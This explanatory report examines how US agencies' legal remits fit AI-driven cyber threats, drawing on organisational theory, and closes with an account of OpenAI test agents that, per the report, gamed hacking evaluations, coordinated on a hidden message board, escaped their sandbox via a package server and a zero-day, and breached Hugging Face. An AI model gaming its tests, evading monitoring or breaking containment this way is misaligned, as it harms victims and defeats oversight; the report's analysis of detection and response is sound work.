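# Government response to AI-driven threats that fit no agency's remit: institutional limits and the divide between cybersecurity and cyberwarfare

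## Who handles a cyberattack, and why some AI-driven threats are hard to assign

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive believed there was no malicious intent behind the attack.

Governments divide security work by type of threat. The police handle crime, intelligence services handle espionage, the armed forces handle armed attack, and regulators handle accidents. Cyberattacks have always been hard to assign this way, because the victim often cannot tell at first whether a teenager, a gang or a foreign army is responsible. AI makes this harder, because an AI agent (an AI model that takes actions on computers over many steps without a person directing each one) can carry out an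 intrusion from start to finish, even when no person has told it to. Such unauthorised access to a computer system is called an uninstructed intrusion. It has a victim and causes damage, as a crime does, but there may be no culprit. Which arm of government should respond, and what the law allows it to do, became practical questions in the United States during 2026.

### The agencies

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, does most of the civilian government's cyber defence, which involves protecting networks and restoring them after an intrusion. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies about their own systems, but can only offer advice and technical help to everyone else. This limits its reach because private companies own and run most of the country's critical infrastructure (power, banking, hospitals,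 telephones) and with few exceptions have no duty to cooperate, as Andrew Faulhaber notes in *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS. Faulhaber adds that CISA is the national coordinator in a major cyberattack but has no clear power to direct the agencies it coordinates.

The FBI investigates cyberattacks. Its agents collect evidence under warrant, seize servers and arrest suspects, and prosecutors elsewhere in the Justice Department take the cases to court.

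The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications. It also helps guard the government's classified and military networks, which officials call national security systems. Under a presidential memorandum of June 2026, the NSA's director may issue emergency directives to protect those systems in response to "intelligence of adversary capability and intent" to target them, as SecurityWeek reported. US Cyber Command, a military command, carries out cyber warfare, that is, operations in or through an opponent's networks. It may break into foreign systems and disable them when the president or the secretary of defence gives the order. (Since September 2025 the Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War, and recent documents contain both.)

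Two much smaller bodies matter because of what they know or whom they advise. Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy from inside the White House. It has about 85 staff and few powers of its own, according to Frazier's *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests AI models that developers submit voluntarily, often before release and with their safeguards reduced or removed. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release from NIST, CAISI's parent institute.

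CAISI probably has the best technical understanding of AI models in the civilian government, but it has no legal power to make anyone act on it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre as peripheral even to the Commerce Department's own decision in June 2026 to impose export controls on two Anthropic models. The centre's budget for fiscal 2026 was $10 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs closer to $100 million a year. By October the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US AI testing agency officials to move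 to White House*.

At the end of November 2026, several of these bodies had no permanent leader. President Trump had removed the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, earlier that month. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, was filling in as cyber director while Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, awaited Senate confirmation. The nominee to run CISA was also awaiting confirmation and had faced hostile questions from senators about proposed budget and staff cuts, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) noted that CAISSI had no permanent head. The White House announced that it would put its cyber policy and operations teams, including ONCD, under the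 National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. According to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, it gave no completion date, and CISA had by then added more than 200 people and expected to hire another 400.

### Four bodies of law

An agency needs legal authority to take a given action against a given kind of target. In US security work, that authority comes mostly from four titles (numbered parts) of the United States Code, the compiled federal statutes, and officials routinely refer to powers by title number. Title 6 covers homeland security and is the basis for CISA's work. Title 10 covers the armed forces, including Cyber Command. Title 18 covers federal crimes and the rules for investigating and prosecuting them. Title 50, on war and national defence, contains most of the law on intelligence, including the rules for electronic surveillance and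 covert action.

Suppose an attacker is working from a rented server abroad. Under Title 50, the NSA can secretly copy what is on it as foreign intelligence. Under Title 10, Cyber Command can knock it offline as a military operation. Under Title 18, the FBI can ask police in the host country to preserve the data and can use the result in court. CISA can do none of this, but under Title 6 it can warn the companies under attack and help them fix the vulnerability. The NSA and Cyber Command may take almost identical technical steps, but their operations differ in purpose, chain of approval and the committee of Congress that is told afterwards.

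If the same server were in Ohio, the military and intelligence options would mostly disappear, because Cyber Command and the NSA operate chiefly against foreign targets. The FBI would become the main agency that could act against it. AI agents running on rented cloud computers could be in the United States and abroad at the same time.

The main hacking offence, section 1030 of Title 18, applies to people who access a computer without authorisation, and generally requires that they did so knowingly or intentionally. In June 2026, President Trump directed the Attorney General to prioritise cases against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer" in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The same passage covers the use of AI agents to obtain data unlawfully. In each case a person uses AI as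 a tool, so the order adds little where the AI did something its operator did not want.

### Who does what under Directive 41

President Obama set out how these agencies should work together in Presidential Policy Directive 41, *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). The directive defines a "cyber incident" as an event on or through a computer network that jeopardises, or is about to jeopardise, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, networks, the infrastructure they control or the information on them. An incident is "significant" if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations or the economy, or to public confidence, civil liberties, health or safety. Agencies respond to any incident with three simultaneous lines of effort. For a significant incident, each line has a lead agency formally responsible for coordinating the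 other agencies.

Threat response deals with whoever is behind the incident. It includes investigating at the victim's site, gathering evidence, attributing the attack (establishing who or what carried it out, and who is responsible), finding other victims, and looking for ways to pursue and disrupt the attacker. The Justice Department leads this work through the FBI and a joint investigative task force. Obama said he gave it the lead because significant incidents often involve at least the possibility of a state actor or some other connection with national security.

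Asset response deals with the victim's systems. Responders provide technical help, close vulnerabilities, and work out who else is exposed and whether the damage could spread through a whole sector. Homeland Security leads this work, originally through a centre whose work CISA has since absorbed. Government Technology's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD 41 United States Cyber Incident Coordination* compares a cyber incident to arson, with asset responders as the firefighters and threat responders as the police.

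The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support, which provides both with analysis of the wider threat and identifies what the government does not know. A federal agency that is attacked must also manage the effects on its own operations, customers and staff, as a private company does without government help.

The agencies meet in a temporary body, the Cyber Unified Coordination Group, but each keeps control of its own people and equipment. Obama expressly left every agency's existing authorities unchanged. Cyber Command has no lead role, and the government uses a separate, mostly classified process to decide whether to strike back through an opponent's networks.

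The directive's definition of an incident depends little on whether there is an attacker. The opening paragraph lists malfunction and human error alongside malicious activity as dangers to networks, and the test for an incident concerns harm to systems, whatever the cause. An intrusion that nobody ordered therefore qualifies. Asset response still applies, since a stolen password needs changing no matter who or what stole it. Threat response is harder because half the listed activities (pursuit, disruption, attribution) require a person behind the intrusion.

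Directive 41 is probably still in force. An earlier Trump order on infrastructure resilience had agencies review several response policies, but not Directive 41, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. Citing four people familiar with the plans, DiMolfetta later reported in *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* that officials would re-examine the directive and NSPM-13 as part of a new national cyber strategy. NSPM-13 is the classified memorandum covering which agencies may launch cyber operations. No successor to the directive seems to have come out of that review. Faulhaber, writing after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in spring 2026, still described the coordination group as the way the government intends to synchronise its response to a major attack.

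Some of the offices involved in carrying out the directive have changed, though. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) made the president's Cybersecurity Coordinator, "or an equivalent successor", chair of the Cyber Response Group, the committee that coordinates policy during a significant incident. The first Trump administration abolished the post in 2018, as Frazier recounts. The National Cyber Director looks like the natural successor, but that post was created three years later, so the 2016 annex could not name it.

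The administration has also added new arrangements alongside the old ones. Executive Order 14409 put the Treasury in charge of forming a clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, to find and check software flaws and coordinate their repair. In August 2026 Trump signed a memorandum letting law enforcement use cyber operations against foreign criminal organisations. The Homeland Security Task Force's National Coordination Center runs the programme under two executive directors, one from Justice and one from Homeland Security, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). Vetted private contractors may take part under federal control, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations*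 (2026).

Then in October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a panel under Clayton with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its charter includes reviewing how the government learns of AI-related breaches and how it could respond better "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. On that wording, the review starts from the powers agencies already have.

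### Four kinds of AI-driven threat

Attacks that people carry out with AI agents are the easiest to assign. A gang or a foreign intelligence service picks the target and the agents do the work, so governments can still use their existing powers against the people responsible. However, Faulhaber expects AI to put large-scale attacks within reach of terrorist organisations and individuals as well as states. If that is right, investigators will be less able to infer from an attack's sophistication who is behind it, and so whether it is a matter for the courts or the military.

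When an AI system breaks in without being instructed to and its developer can be found, the case fits the FBI's role less well. Asset responders can still help the victim. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, which is damage they know how to deal with. But once investigators reach the developer, they find a known company that is within reach and probably as keen as anyone to learn what went wrong. There may still be negligence to punish, but the more useful questions, like those after an industrial accident, are why the containment failed and whether other companies are running tests in the same way. None of the three lead agencies under Directive 41 is an accident investigator. The Hugging Face case doesn't seem to be isolated. In August, Edacheril Mathew, chief information officer of the Defense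 Intelligence Agency, pointed to recent incidents at three major AI companies in which AI systems had broken out of their test environments, as ExecutiveGov reported.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress on the June order, describes an apparent shift in federal attention from AI safety, such as building human values into models, to AI security, such as protecting AI from outside attack. The order refers to hardening systems against "external threats". OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face came seven weeks later.

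A threat could also come from agents that nobody controls. This would be the clearest case of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, contain or stop an AI system. It is still hypothetical at scale. The agents might keep operating, perhaps on rented or hijacked machines, after their developer has lost the ability to shut them down, or they might have no identifiable developer. Arrest, sanctions and deterrence all work by giving a person or government a reason to stop, and here no person or government would be in control. That leaves technical measures against the machines the agents run on. The FBI has some authority over the machines in the United States and Cyber Command over some of those abroad, but no single agency has a clear mandate for all of them.

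This differs from an attack by an unknown party who may yet be identified, such as the "unidentified actor" behind the national blackout in Faulhaber's opening scenario. In the first days, however, responders could not distinguish these two situations from each other or from an uninstructed intrusion. Hugging Face publicly described an attack by an autonomous agent system, and reported it to law enforcement, five days before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible.

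The last kind of threat exists before any attack. A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, may be so good at finding software flaws that releasing it would be dangerous. Anthropic decided in the spring of 2026 not to release Claude Mythos to the public for this reason. The UK's AI Security Institute had measured a 73 percent success rate for it on expert-level hacking exercises, a figure CSIS cites. Directive 41 comes close to covering this case because, under it, a cyber incident "may include a vulnerability in an information system". That could include each flaw a model finds, but not the model itself, which is a means of finding flaws in other people's systems. Calling the model an incident would also do little good, because the lead agencies' tools are for investigating attackers and repairing networks.

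Executive Order 14409 was an attempt to fill this gap. The NSA's director decides which models are dangerous enough to be "covered frontier models", and developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access before they share such a model with other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and Trump explicitly ruled out reading the section as a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or if the criteria are too narrow. It also noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it.

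AI models that find software flaws can also cause harm without an attacker. By November, patches for flaws that AI had identified had caused a string of outages at banks, airlines, federal agencies and technology companies, according to the Hindustan Times report.

The table lists the main categories of threat, with the agencies and tools available for each. The fourth column gives what must be true of the adversary for the tool to work, and the last column shows which AI-driven threats the tool doesn't cover.

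| Threat category | Responsible agency | Tool available | What must be true of the adversary | AI-driven threats outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer crime | FBI and Justice Department | Warrants, seizures, arrests and prosecution (Title 18) | A person who meant to break in | Uninstructed intrusions, in most cases; agents nobody controls; dangerous models before an attack |
| Organised cybercrime from abroad | National Coordination Center, under Justice and Homeland Security | Cyber operations, with vetted contractors (August 2026 memorandum) | A foreign criminal organisation | Everything except people attacking with agents, and those only if they belong to such an organisation |
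| Espionage and threats to national security systems | NSA | Foreign intelligence collection (Title 50); emergency directives | A foreign adversary with both capability and intent | Uninstructed intrusions; agents nobody controls, which have the capability but no sponsor whose intent the NSA could discover |
| Hostile military or state operations | Cyber Command | Military operations in foreign networks (Title 10) | A foreign opponent, usually a state | Uninstructed intrusions by a domestic developer's models; agents nobody controls, in doubt; dangerous models before an attack |
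| Damage to civilian networks | CISA | Technical help (Title 6); binding directives to civilian federal agencies | Nothing | Dangerous models, until somebody has a specific flaw to repair |
| Dangerous abilities in a new model | NSA and CAISI; Commerce Department for export controls | Voluntary testing before release; export controls | No adversary needed, but a developer who comes forward or whom the government can restrain | Agents nobody controls; models whose developers stay away or are out of reach |

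The entry for Cyber Command is the most debatable. Agents running on foreign servers are at least foreign targets, and a president who wanted to remove them would probably find lawyers willing to defend the operation. The CISA row has the fewest gaps, but the agency's tools can only limit the damage, not stop the agents causing it.

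## Why agencies built around known threats misread new ones

Most of the tools in the table above work only against a particular kind of adversary. Since the 1960s, political scientists and sociologists have studied how governments respond to events that don't fit their preparations, mostly military surprises, terrorism and industrial disasters. They found that agencies prepare for the threats they know, and tend to either treat a new threat as a familiar one or fail to respond to it.

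### How agencies turn events into cases

Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968) examines why the United States responded to Soviet missiles in Cuba with a naval blockade. Analysts usually explained such decisions as if a government were one person choosing the best way to reach a goal. Allison proposed two alternatives. One treats government action as the result of bargaining among officials. The other, his organisational process model, treats it as the output of large organisations following existing routines.

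In this second model, a government divides its problems among agencies, and each attends to a narrow set. Because hundreds of people have to act together, an agency writes standard operating procedures, which are rules simple enough for all its staff to learn. It combines these into rehearsed programmes, such as fighting an enemy unit. An agency has only a few programmes, each needs a trigger, and nobody can change one much once it is running. Since the agency can't predict the future, it picks a few standard scenarios and trains for those. The US Tactical Air Command, for example, designed its planes and trained its pilots to fight enemy aircraft, and largely kept doing so even when they were more likely to be needed to support ground troops in Vietnam.

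Political leaders can choose only from what the agencies have prepared. By Allison's account, Tsar Nicholas II had two options in 1914, full mobilisation or none, because the Russian army had no procedure for a partial one.

Allison took his clearest example from Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor. In the days before the attack, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, Admiral Kimmel, received a war warning, a report that Japan had changed its codes, deciphered orders telling Japanese embassies to destroy their code machines, and word from the FBI that the local Japanese consul was burning papers. The Navy nonetheless kept to the same routine on 7 December as on the day before, though a reader today would expect it to have sent the fleet to sea and aircraft to patrol the island.

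In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, partly reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling described "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A contingency that planners haven't seriously considered looks strange to them, so they think it improbable and see no need to consider it.

Better forecasting could correct the error Schelling described, but it would not be enough to correct the one Allison described. American forces in the Philippines had nine hours' warning before the Japanese attacked, and the attack still succeeded. General MacArthur had ordered the heavy bombers to a safer airfield after the war warning of 27 November, but the Army had not moved them and had instead kept reinforcing the island, which it knew how to do.

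The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that each agency builds its culture around its critical tasks. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) summarises his account: front-line staff define that culture through their daily work and pass it on, while executives guard the agency's turf and autonomy. Guarding turf can mean refusing new work, even though more work usually brings more money. The policy consultant who blogs as davekasten collects examples from the book. The FBI did not want money for narcotics investigations because its agents could not "solve" drug trafficking as they could a kidnapping. The Agriculture Department tried to give up the food stamp programme, which made up two thirds of its budget. The Social Security Administration was good at paying pensions, but morale collapsed when Congress added disability benefits, which required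 staff to judge whether claimants qualified.

If a developer's models broke into a computer system without being told to, the FBI could likewise find the case unattractive, because it would probably not end in an arrest. davekasten lists preparing for superintelligent programs among the jobs that existing agencies may resist, and suggests creating new agencies that want those jobs.

### What went wrong before September 2001

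Amy Zegart's *Spying Blind* (2007), the most thorough study of the problem, examines how American intelligence agencies failed to adapt to terrorism after the Cold War. In January 2000 the CIA photographed Khalid al-Mihdhar at an al-Qaeda meeting in Malaysia. It learned his full name, his passport number and that he held a US visa, but did not put him on the State Department's watch list until 23 August 2001. He had entered the country and begun flying lessons months earlier, and nineteen days after the listing he helped crash an airliner into the Pentagon.

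Zegart's explanation is that the CIA had little need during the Cold War to keep foreign terrorists out of the country, so it had no formal training or settled process for adding them to the watchlist. One CIA employee told investigators that watchlisting was "not incumbent" even on the agency's bin Laden unit.

The agencies' leaders knew about the threat. The CIA's director, George Tenet, declared war on bin Laden in a December 1998 memo, and the FBI formally made terrorism its first priority the same year. Yet only 6 percent of FBI staff were working on counterterrorism at the time of the September 11 attacks. In the summer of 2001, the bureau's offices in Phoenix, Minneapolis and New York each had a clue to the plot, but the agents working on each case didn't know about the other two cases.

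Outsiders had also told the agencies what to fix. Zegart reviewed a dozen unclassified studies from 1991 to 2001 and found 340 recommendations aimed at the intelligence agencies. Officials implemented 35 and took no action on 268.

Zegart gives three reasons why government agencies adapt badly. Organisations resist changing themselves, politicians gain little by forcing them to change, and the American system gives opponents many chances to block a reform. Most companies adapt badly too, as the National Academies note, but failing companies go bankrupt and others replace them. Government agencies rarely close. Zegart cites a study by Herbert Kaufman in which 85 percent of a sample of agencies from 1923 still existed fifty years later.

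Erik Dahl's review of Amy Zegart's *Spying Blind* notes that not all experts accept failure to adapt as the main explanation for the September 11 attacks. Responsible Statecraft (2021) argues that the CIA did adapt. It brought officers from different agencies together in a counterterrorism centre and set up its bin Laden unit well before he became famous, and by early 2001 the intelligence agencies were naming his group as the top threat to the country. The two accounts could both be true, since the CIA got the strategic warning right but still had no routine for adding suspects to a watchlist.

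After the September 11 attacks, the United States created a Director of National Intelligence, a National Counterterrorism Center and the Department of Homeland Security. Zegart's 2021 *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again*, from the Hoover Institution, describes this as the largest restructuring of American intelligence since 1947. It was designed to counter terrorism, and she argued that AI and other new technologies required the agencies to adapt again.

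### Plans that mainly reassure

Agencies write plans for events they have never faced. In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke called many of these plans "fantasy documents" because they convince the public that experts are in charge but give the experts no realistic way to do what they promise. One was the US Postal Service's plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war. It covered the chain of command and the available transport, but members of Congress wondered who would be left to write letters, according to Mauro F. Guillén's review (2001).

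Guillén also explains how sensible people come to write such plans. Managers treat a rare disaster they don't understand as a version of one they do. Electric utilities, for instance, based their plans for nuclear accidents on plans that had worked for natural disasters. He suspects that such a plan is worse than none, because staff become less vigilant once they believe they have one. A government could make the same mistake by planning for AI agents as if they were just faster versions of ordinary hackers.

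### The sequence in five steps

Taken together, these works suggest how a government comes to mishandle a new kind of threat:

1. An agency writes a trigger for a threat it knows, such as a suspect, a foreign power or a terrorist group.
2. Something harmful happens that does not meet the trigger's conditions, so no programme starts.
3. The event has no owner. Each agency can truthfully say that it falls outside its remit, and some are glad that it does.
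4. Time passes while officials wait for more information or pass the matter around.
5. Pressure builds until somebody has to act, and officials choose a response because the tool for it already exists, whether or not it suits the problem.

The Hugging Face intrusion matches the first two steps better than the rest. Threat responders had no culprit to pursue, but OpenAI, the developer, soon came forward. Nobody knows how long the government would have taken to find an owner if OpenAI had stayed silent.

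The Commerce Department's use of export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026 looks like the fifth step. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreign buyers. The government had no domestic licensing system for AI models, so it used the compulsory power it had.

This sequence is more useful for finding weak points in a procedure than for predicting what an agency will do. Allison offered his propositions as tendencies that hold "more or less" in a particular case. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the internal logic of his models and concluded that they needed substantial reformulation.

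### What the categories are good for

Allison also explained that agencies keep their routines because, given the same people, time and money, a good standard procedure produces better results on average than treating every case afresh. He compared this to American football, in which eleven players run a rehearsed play instead of each doing what they think best. But routines work less well in unusual cases. Handling a thousand ransomware attacks quickly may justify handling one strange intrusion badly, but not if AI makes strange intrusions common or if a single one could be catastrophic.

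Specialisation also builds expertise, because people who see the same kind of case every week get good at it. According to Law & Liberty, Wilson ended his book by noting how well routine government works, with Americans able to get drinkable water instantly and a passport in a week.

Categories also limit agencies' power. The FBI needs warrants because its cases may end in court, and Cyber Command stays mostly out of domestic networks because its job is to fight foreign opponents. An agency that could act against anything it considered threatening would respond faster to an uninstructed intrusion, but it could also search or shut down almost anyone's computers. Zegart argues that legislators design agencies to treat everyone alike, and that the detailed rules that achieve this also make agencies slow to change.

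Emergency managers prepare for unknown causes through all-hazards planning, which focuses on the effects that many disasters share, such as power cuts, overcrowded hospitals and failed communications. Asset response under Directive 41 already works much like this. Clarke does not reject planning, and Guillén notes that Clarke reviewed several disasters that realistic plans had made less severe.

All-hazards planning is organised around effects, so it helps only as far as those effects are familiar. A hospital can restore its records from a backup no matter who wiped them. But if AI agents that nobody controlled had wiped them, someone would also have to stop the agents, and an all-hazards plan assigns that job to no one.

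### Two rival explanations

The explanations so far attribute misread threats to the structure of government, meaning its categories, routines and remits. Two simpler explanations are that an agency may have the right job but too few people or too little money to do it, or that political leaders may have chosen to weaken or bypass it.

Agencies often attribute their failures to a lack of resources. In 2014 an intruder ran through much of the White House before an off-duty agent who happened to be nearby caught him. Afterwards, the Secret Service suggested that it needed more resources, according to Law & Liberty's *Competency in Administration*.

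The second appeals to politicians. In December 1999, when President Clinton's senior officials were meeting daily about terrorist threats, the government stopped a plot to bomb Los Angeles airport. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief under both Clinton and George W. Bush, later argued that the same attention would have brought vital information to light in the summer of 2001. Zegart disagrees, noting that a customs inspector caught the bomber because he seemed fidgety, and that her service was not on heightened alert. Zegart also points to the FBI under Robert Mueller, a determined leader who took over a week before the September 11 attacks and had strong support from Congress and the White House. By 2005 the bureau had spent $170 million on an electronic case-file system that did not work.

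A useful test is whether more staff with the same remit would have changed the outcome. If so, the problem was capacity. If not, but the same staff with the same legal powers would have done better under leaders who wanted their help, the problem was political. If neither change would have made much difference, the problem was probably structural.

Allison describes a case in which extra staff made no difference. In March 1940 General Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, asked for a branch to evaluate incoming intelligence. Army intelligence received more people but assigned them to its existing espionage programme, and at the end of 1941 it was still concerned almost entirely with subversion. It is less clear whether more staff would have prevented the CIA's failure to watch-list al-Mihdhar. Only five analysts were assigned to bin Laden on the day of the attacks, and a larger team might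 have followed up more leads. But if its members had also believed that watch-listing was someone else's job, al-Mihdhar could still have entered the country.

### Applying the test to CISA

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 at the latest count in June 2026, according to MeriTalk, a drop of 28 percent. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* puts the loss at roughly a third, through buyouts and budget cuts.

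CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, gave conflicting accounts of the effects of the cuts. In November 2025 he wrote to staff that they had limited what the agency could do and that about 40 percent of posts in key areas were vacant, according to a memo obtained by Cybersecurity Dive. In January he told a House committee that "we have the staff that we need", Cybersecurity Dive reported. That month, congressional negotiators agreed on a spending bill that would let CISA fill some "critical" posts, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026).

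A shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security followed. CISA planned to furlough most of its staff, as Defense One's *CISA to furlough most of its workforce under impending DHS shutdown* (2026) reported in February. By April, staffing had dropped to about 40 percent, according to MeriTalk, although the department had just recalled the furloughed workers. Gottumukkala's successor, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers that the shutdown also prevented CISA from doing much of its usual preparation and outreach, as Nextgov's *CISA resources ‘more limited than I would like’ amid shutdown* (2026) reported. For fiscal 2027, the administration proposed cutting as much as $707 million and 766 jobs by Axios' count, or nearly 900 jobs by MeriTalk's.

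CISA was in this condition when Anthropic announced Mythos. Andersen joined early White House calls with technology companies but had little influence on the response, a source told Axios. Another source described CISA as "at the table, not in the game". The new clearinghouse for software flaws went to the Treasury, although CISA had until then been central to identifying exploitable flaws and warning people about them.

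Politics seems to explain CISA's small role better than a lack of staff does. The agency's legal remit had not shrunk, and former officials said that earlier administrations would typically have given it a larger part in such discussions. According to a source familiar with Trump's thinking, he associates the agency with Chris Krebs, its former director, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. This motive is uncertain because the source is anonymous. More staff would probably have helped somewhat, since CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, and Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, told Axios that it lacked "the bench strength" to advise policymakers as it normally would.

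Two members of Congress agreed that the administration had weakened CISA but disagreed about why. In May, Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, said officials had not realised how much the agency contributed to cyber defence. James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, called the damage intentional, MeriTalk reported. On either account, political decisions largely caused the staff shortage.

Capacity matters most in CISA's everyday work of warning and helping the organisations that run critical infrastructure. An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know who at the agency should receive their threat intelligence. More staff could fix that without a change in the agency's remit. They could also help local governments and small utilities that cannot defend themselves, though some experts doubted that CISA protected critical infrastructure effectively even before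 the cuts.

In the Hugging Face intrusion, CISA with all 3,300 employees could have offered Hugging Face more help and perhaps warned other potential victims sooner. It still would have had no power to inspect OpenAI's tests or make OpenAI explain what its models had done. That limit was structural, because even with political favour, CISA would have needed a change in the law to gain that power.

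By June the administration had begun to reverse course. CISA was making nearly 200 job offers that month, according to Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026), and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin wanted about 600 hires in all. In September hundreds of recruits were still waiting for a start date, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In November, after weeks of outages and cyberattacks, the White House said CISA was scrapping its hiring limits, according to Townhall. The timing fits Allison's observation that organisations change sharply only after a crisis. Even 600 hires would bring CISA only to about 3,000 people if nobody else left. The agency has also had no Senate-confirmed director during Trump's second term, according to CyberScoop's *Nick Andersen*. The current nominee is Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir.

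The new recruits will probably strengthen work that CISA already does. CISA's November 2025 hiring plan prioritized state and regional coordinators, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Its October 2026 strategy, *CISA 2030*, calls for finding and removing adversaries' footholds in critical infrastructure, making that infrastructure more resilient, and keeping emergency communications running, according to ExecutiveGov. Hospitals and utilities should benefit. But neither the hiring nor the strategy would make CISA responsible for finding out why an AI developer's test got loose, so the extra staff would leave that gap open, much as added staff did in Army intelligence in 1941.

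## Noticing and reporting an intrusion by AI agents

No agency can respond to an intrusion that nobody has noticed. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI missed several warnings over almost eight weeks. Hugging Face detected the attack but could not tell where it came from, and the FBI heard about it because Hugging Face called.

### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into software by exploiting a particular flaw. To see the models' full ability, the company had switched off some of their safeguards and relied on isolation instead. Each agent ran in a sandbox with no direct internet access and fetched the software packages it needed through a shared internal server.

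In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI said that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and some of them were probably impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, and the package server was one of the few things they could reach.

Agents had first written a file to that server on 20 April. By mid-May, agents in training runs were leaving notes there for one another, and the notes grew into a message board. On 26 May agents used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

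On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. The next day, responders discovered that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter access and told the software's developer about the flaw. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and they then got around the remaining controls with a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it.

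The responders knew how to repair a compromised server, so they repaired it and restarted the tests, much as Allison would have predicted. The incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board, although on-call staff had come across it a week earlier. Each early signal was also weak. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, notes that the agents' reconnaissance showed up as low-confidence probes, none of which was enough on its own to make anyone escalate.

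OpenAI now uses automated monitors to check the models' written reasoning and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The teams on call are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, by contrast, the test kept running because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. OpenAI says the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what to look for when it expanded the system.

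### The attack and its discovery

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives the fullest outside account of the agents' behaviour in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that roughly 1,200 agents used a new message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are approximate because the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

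The agents were trying to cheat on their tests. Hugging Face believes they were looking for the solutions, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked. The agents collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, then exploited weaknesses in how the site processes datasets. On 11 July they ran their first commands on one of its production machines. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

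Hugging Face's security software uses a language model to sort real warnings from noise, and it detected the attack by linking several signals. To work out what the intruder had done, staff submitted the attack logs to commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could download and run themselves. They finished the analysis in hours, and Hugging Face said such work would usually take days.

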